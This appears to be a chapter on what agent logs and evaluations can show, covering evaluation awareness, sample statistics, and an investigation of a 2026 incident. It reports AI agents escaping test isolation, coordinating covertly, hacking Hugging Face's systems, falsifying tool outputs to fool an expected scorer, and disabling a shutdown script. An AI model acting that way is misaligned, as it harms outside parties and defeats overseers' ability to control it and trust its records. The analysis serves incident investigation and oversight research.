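An auditor could not have determined from the original log which of the two motives the agent had, because the action is the same whether an agent removes the shutdown script's permission to run in order to survive or to finish its task. The prompt variants helped because the two explanations predicted different behaviour once the instructions were clear.

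### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test logs will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use. Suspicion can also make a model look less safe. In 33% of Gemini's non-compliant runs without an advance warning, the model considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With a warning that it must comply, there were fewer non-compliant runs, but the share in which it considered this rose to 89%. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore have been an attempt to solve a puzzle.

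In an early study of this problem, published in September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information. In their tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation, and experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. The training may therefore have helped less than the test results suggested.

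Those models are old now, but later work supports the same conclusion. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of a scenario being fake, the model began to attempt blackmail in some runs. A model can also be aware that it is being tested without saying so, as in the Mythos Preview transcripts described earlier, so searching the stated reasoning for words like "test" will miss some cases.

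The benchmark *EvalDetectBench* (September 2026) measures evaluation awareness partly by replaying real conversations and agent sessions. Its largest source of real sessions supplies 115 examples from 29 models and five harnesses. The researchers could not recreate the users' computers, so the model sees earlier tool calls in the conversation but has no working tools. They also had to infer the harness for many of the sessions. Such a replay may look artificial to the model, which would make real use harder to distinguish from a test.

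Another weakness of published tests is that later models may have seen them in training. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran two well-known scenarios, one about blackmail and one about corporate espionage, and found no harmful action in 48 attempts. It concludes that a real test needs harder and less public scenarios. To reduce the problem, the shop could send its test requests through the same channel as real ones, with similar names and amounts, and compare the resulting logs with a random sample from ordinary use.

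### What 20 runs can show

An approximate 95% interval for a rate p measured in n independent runs is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the agent breaks the 30-day rule in 10 of 20 runs, the simple 95% confidence interval for the rate is 28% to 72%. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples, is about 30% to 70%. The shop would know that the problem is common, but not whether it affects a third of late requests or two thirds. If a second model broke the rule in 5 of 20 runs, the 25-point difference could still be due to chance.

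If nothing goes wrong, the formula wrongly gives an interval of zero width. Instead, one can ask how high the true rate could be while still leaving a 5% chance of seeing no events:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Twenty clean runs give an upper bound of about 15%, and DeepMind's 1,000 compliant runs give about 0.3%. The 48 harmless attempts in *Narration-of-Thought* give about 6% overall, but there were only three in each of 16 experimental conditions. The exact bound for a single condition is 63%, so three harmless attempts are only weak evidence that harmful ones are rare in that condition.

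These calculations assume that the runs are independent, which is rarely true if an evaluator repeats the same few requests. With m repeats per request and a correlation of r between repeats, n runs carry about as much information about the average rate as

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent runs. If the shop tests 20 requests ten times each and r is 0.5, its 200 runs are worth about 36. *Mind the GAP* had this problem because its tests treated three repeats of each set-up as independent. When the researchers kept only one repeat, 13 of the 16 significant differences between prompts remained, including the effect of the safety reminder on all six models.

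### A crossed design for the refund agent

To find out whether a conclusion holds for other models and prompts, an evaluator should vary both in the same experiment. The shop could test its old and new models with three system prompts: the current one, a paraphrase, and one that adds "keep customers happy". Each combination would face the same 50 late refund requests, four times each. That makes 1,200 runs, or 200 per combination. Suppose the agent issues forbidden refunds at these rates:

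| Model | Current prompt | Paraphrase | "Keep customers happy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 4% | 5% | 10% |
| New | 4% | 4% | 30% |

If the shop tested only the current prompt, the models would look equally safe. The added sentence raises the old model's rate by 6 points and the new model's by 26. The difference between these changes, 20 points, is the interaction between model and prompt. If the shop averaged over the prompts, it would see that the new model is worse but miss that the added sentence causes most of the problem. Measuring an interaction takes roughly twice as many runs per combination as measuring a simple difference with the same precision.

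The experiment should include requests that the agent ought to approve. Otherwise, a model that never issues refunds would get a perfect score. Everything else has to stay the same. For comparisons between harnesses, *MedicalHarness* (2026) lists the tasks, the model version, the serving software, the context window, the time limit and the set of random seeds.

If the shop might also change its harness, it should add a second harness to the design. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing at least two models in each of two harnesses and publishing a description of each harness. In the paper's test of three models in three harnesses, the harness accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as the model, and changing the harness reversed the order of two models in six of nine comparisons.

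Those figures are less striking given that the researchers chose models with similar scores and harnesses that ranged from minimal to elaborate, so the harness was almost bound to matter more than the model. If the models were exactly tied, chance alone would reverse about half of the comparisons, and some of the reversals depended on a lead of half a percentage point, or one result in 200. A crossed design can reveal an interaction between model and harness, but only with enough runs to distinguish it from noise.

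If 1,200 runs are too expensive, the shop should usually cut repeats before it cuts requests. Running 200 different requests once each gives a better estimate of the average rate than running 50 requests four times each. The shop should still repeat some requests, because with only one run of each, it can't tell whether the agent always fails on certain requests or occasionally fails on all of them.

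## What could logs establish about the 2026 Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and must exploit that vulnerability to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents with its usual cyber safeguards off, and intended to isolate them from each other. Some of them found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

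Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its network on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion the next day. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published an independent one. With Hugging Face's reconstruction, there are three reports on the incident, drawn from different records.

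### Three sets of records

| Record | Who wrote it | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's log of the attack | Hugging Face's systems, plus logs from a code sandbox that the agents had used | Could not identify the model or its operator |
| OpenAI's transcripts | The models (reasoning and tool calls); the agents' containers (results); OpenAI's harness (the file) | Agents could interfere with the results |
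| Message board | The agents | Anyone on the board could post under any name |

The transcripts contained the models' raw reasoning, which outsiders almost never see for OpenAI's hosted models. They included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions.

The agents wrote their messages as folder names in a shared software package store. OpenAI copied the relevant part of the store on 20 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the copy held about 1.2 million entries that the agents had marked as messages. Most were fragments of files, and together the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

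Like any unauthenticated log, the board could not by itself establish who wrote each message. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another, and agents then began to sign some messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had posted public keys, and they had signed 429 messages. To attribute an unsigned message, METR had to find the transcript in which an agent wrote it.

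### What 17,600 actions means

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported more than 17,000 recorded events. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later technical timeline, which raised the count to about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters. The actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, about four and a half days, but The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives two and a half days for the same actions.

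The figure counts only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so the true total may be higher. It also isn't a count of operations inside Hugging Face's systems. The period it covers begins more than a day before, according to METR, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials, and two days before the agents first extracted files from a Hugging Face server. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed.

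Hugging Face reconstructed the agents' actions from their logs on the code sandbox and matched them to other records, including its own platform logs. If this was the customer's sandbox that METR and OpenAI describe, the agents had full control of it and could have altered the logs there. The match with the platform logs is therefore important, because the agents would have had to alter both sets of logs.

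Even a perfect match could not have revealed who was behind the attack. Hugging Face wrote in its first disclosure that it didn't know whether the attacker was using a hosted or an open-weight model. OpenAI had to investigate its own network to answer that.

### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first visit. It supplied about 80 transcripts at the start and about 200 more when the investigators asked. They received the full copy of the message board late on the final day.

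On the second visit, they tested how complete the transcripts were. They drew 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned Hugging Face, and searched their transcripts for the agent that wrote each of those 15. They found only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

OpenAI then searched for every ExploitGym transcript from the period that mentioned the board, which brought the total to about 1,300. This time the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages, and probable authors for six more. METR concludes that its transcripts came from the agents responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The sample supports a slightly weaker claim, since 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true share just under 95%.

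Like the independent ledger, the test revealed gaps that the transcripts alone could not have shown. Two of the 100 messages came from periods that a container reset had wiped from an agent's transcript and memory, and the agent later wrote about seeing messages it did not remember sending. But the test can't detect agents that never used this board. METR found some communication elsewhere, which it thinks was a small minority of the total.

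The investigators ordered the actions by estimating a time for each one from clock readings that agents happened to encounter. In about 139,000 checks against known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The checks mostly covered stretches where known times were close together, so the order of events is less certain where they were further apart.

### Models as investigators

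Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. Sol searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand.

They caught several errors. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when drafting a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive.

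Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but says it might have missed some. Another developer's model could have reread a sample, but that would have meant giving it OpenAI's confidential transcripts. The hosted models that Hugging Face first tried as readers refused to process the attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

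### What the agents did

METR's most secure findings are about what the agents did. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

These counts rely on Sol's classifications, so the exact numbers could be wrong. The general picture has better support, because it appears both on the board and in the transcripts, and Hugging Face recorded an intrusion at the same time.

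Some events remain unexplained even with all this material. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR suspects that an outside process killed them but doesn't know, because the transcripts end without recording a cause.

### Three accounts of the motive

Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the agents thought Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. METR concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

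METR had the best evidence about the agents' motives because it could read their reasoning. Sol examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and labelled every motive they expressed. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to choose one primary motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to inspect the labels closely.

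The three accounts are therefore closer than they look, because most agents mentioned both aims. The agents' earlier actions are a reason to prefer METR's view. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They did not submit it because they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained the flag improperly. An agent in that position has less use for a stolen answer than for information about the check. Many agents were also convinced that their tasks had no legitimate solution, and ExploitGym's developers estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of the tasks.

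OpenAI never ran the scoring check that the agents expected, so the flags they already had would have earned full marks. Nobody could have guessed their motive from Hugging Face's logs, because it depended on a false belief about the scorer, which the attack never touched.

Actions can still support modest conclusions about intent. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agents made every destructive cloud request in a mode that only simulates the result, and he inferred that they were not trying to break things. The transcripts offer some support, since one agent wrote that it should avoid rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk. But a simulated request is also a convenient way to find out what a stolen credential permits, so the use of this mode alone doesn't show whether the agents were avoiding damage or testing their access.

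METR is more confident that the agents knew they were acting outside their task. In the transcripts Sol checked for this, agents often wrote that the behaviour was unintended, and METR saw no case where an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the test. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Across all the transcripts, only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried.

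METR is much less sure whether agents hid their actions from people. It found only rare and weak reasoning about evading humans, although a few agents gave malicious code innocent descriptions. It says its searches could have missed stronger examples.

All of this concerns what the agents wrote, and any stated reasoning may leave out part of what caused the behaviour. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many joined, even if no agent wrote that as a reason.

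### Falsified tool calls

Because the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, at least 20% expressed a clear interest in tampering with them, and some succeeded. METR found falsified tool calls in at least 96 of its roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. The share of all tool calls that were falsified would be far smaller.

All the cases METR found were small, easily recognised tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears with the output "SPOOFTEST". METR found no transcript in which an agent used the technique to hide a consequential action, and no successful edit to earlier entries.

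The true share is probably higher, since the search missed at least one transcript that the investigators knew contained a falsified call. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsification altogether. METR argues that if agents had erased all evidence of their actions, it would have seen some attempts of intermediate severity. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on readers that had trouble finding even the obvious cases.

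The falsification can't overturn METR's finding that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, because about 600 participants would remain even if all 96 transcripts were excluded. Claims that something did *not* happen are less certain. METR says it cannot rule out that it missed subtler falsification, or that some agents managed to edit their logs.

The case also adds the agent to the list of people and programs that might corrupt a log. In the order 17 example, entry 5 would read "refund accepted" because the agent had interfered with the reply before the harness saved and sealed it. Tool results normally count as better evidence than the agent's own words, but the agent wrote some of the results in these 96 transcripts.

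The agents' stated reasoning may have been more trustworthy than the rest of the log. METR searched for agents that planned to manipulate their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none, apparently because the agents didn't expect the scorer to read it. In the "SPOOFTEST" case, the agent next wrote in its reasoning that the spoof had worked. An agent that expected investigators to read its reasoning might have been less open.

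An outside record is the best protection against hidden actions, because an agent that hid an action against Hugging Face from its own transcript would still have left traces in Hugging Face's logs. METR took some technical details of the attack from the two companies' timelines. Matching the 17,600 actions Hugging Face recorded to individual transcripts would be a stronger test for hidden actions.

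### OpenAI's report and the independent one

OpenAI's report has much more detail about the damage than METR's. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained administrator-level control of one cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. METR's report has more about how the agents organised themselves and what they wrote. The reports differ on some details. OpenAI says that an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while METR mentions two that worked.

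OpenAI also reports that its agents had used the package store to leave each other notes in May, during training. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a security alert led staff to the logs of an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board, and the on-call staff decided that they did not need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

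OpenAI's and METR's reports agree on the main events, but this is weaker confirmation than if the two investigations had been separate. OpenAI supplied METR's data and drew on METR's findings for its own report. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking that report's claims was outside the agreed scope. Of the three sets of records, Hugging Face's is the only one that OpenAI did not hold.

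### Who controlled the evidence

The main objection to the independent report is that OpenAI, the subject of the investigation, controlled the investigators' access. OpenAI set the dates in scope, and the agreement did not cover how well its safeguards or its own investigation worked. The investigators could request data but not retrieve it themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim passages of reasoning, so many of the published quotations are paraphrases.

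METR also acknowledges that the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction.

The investigators reply that they stand by their substantive conclusions. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to those conclusions. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. They took no payment apart from the credits. They describe the staff as forthcoming and the arrangement as a good precedent.

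OpenAI deserves credit for inviting METR back, but the same history supports the objection. If the investigation had ended after the two planned days, METR would have had a minority of the relevant transcripts and would have missed the falsified tool calls, which it discovered only on the third visit. OpenAI decided whether the investigation would continue. A right to request data under fixed terms would have made METR's findings depend less on the company's goodwill.

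### What a root-cause investigation would need

METR set out its requirements for such investigations on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) had already proposed a list for any incident involving an agent. It sorts possible causes into the system (such as its training data), the context (such as planted instructions) and the agent's cognition (such as a misunderstood request). The table compares that list with METR's requirements, as The Decoder reports them, and with what the investigators had in August.

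| METR's requirement | Closest item in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* | Available in August |
|---|---|---|
| Complete transcripts, or environments to reconstruct the incident | Activity logs; information about the agent's tools | About 1,300 transcripts with small gaps; no direct access to the infrastructure |
| Ability to run every model involved | Access to the system | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Interviews with staff | System documentation | Conversations with nine researchers |
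| Searches of the training data | Training data as a possible cause | Outside the scope |
| Ideally, retraining without parts of the data | None | Outside the scope |

The 2025 list would be enough for many incidents, such as a refund agent that follows instructions hidden in a customer's email. METR asks for more because it wants to know how training produced the behaviour, which requires experiments on the model.

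The August investigation matched METR's list most closely on transcripts and least closely on experiments. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model that drove the attack, so nobody could rerun it with solvable tasks, or without a message board, to see whether it would still attack Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI's report, the research model was in training while agents had an unintended message board and internet access. The model may have learned then that looking for other agents and outside help leads to reward, but the July transcripts could not have settled whether it did. To test this, investigators would need to search those training runs for cases where such behaviour was rewarded, then retrain a model without those cases and compare how the two models behave.
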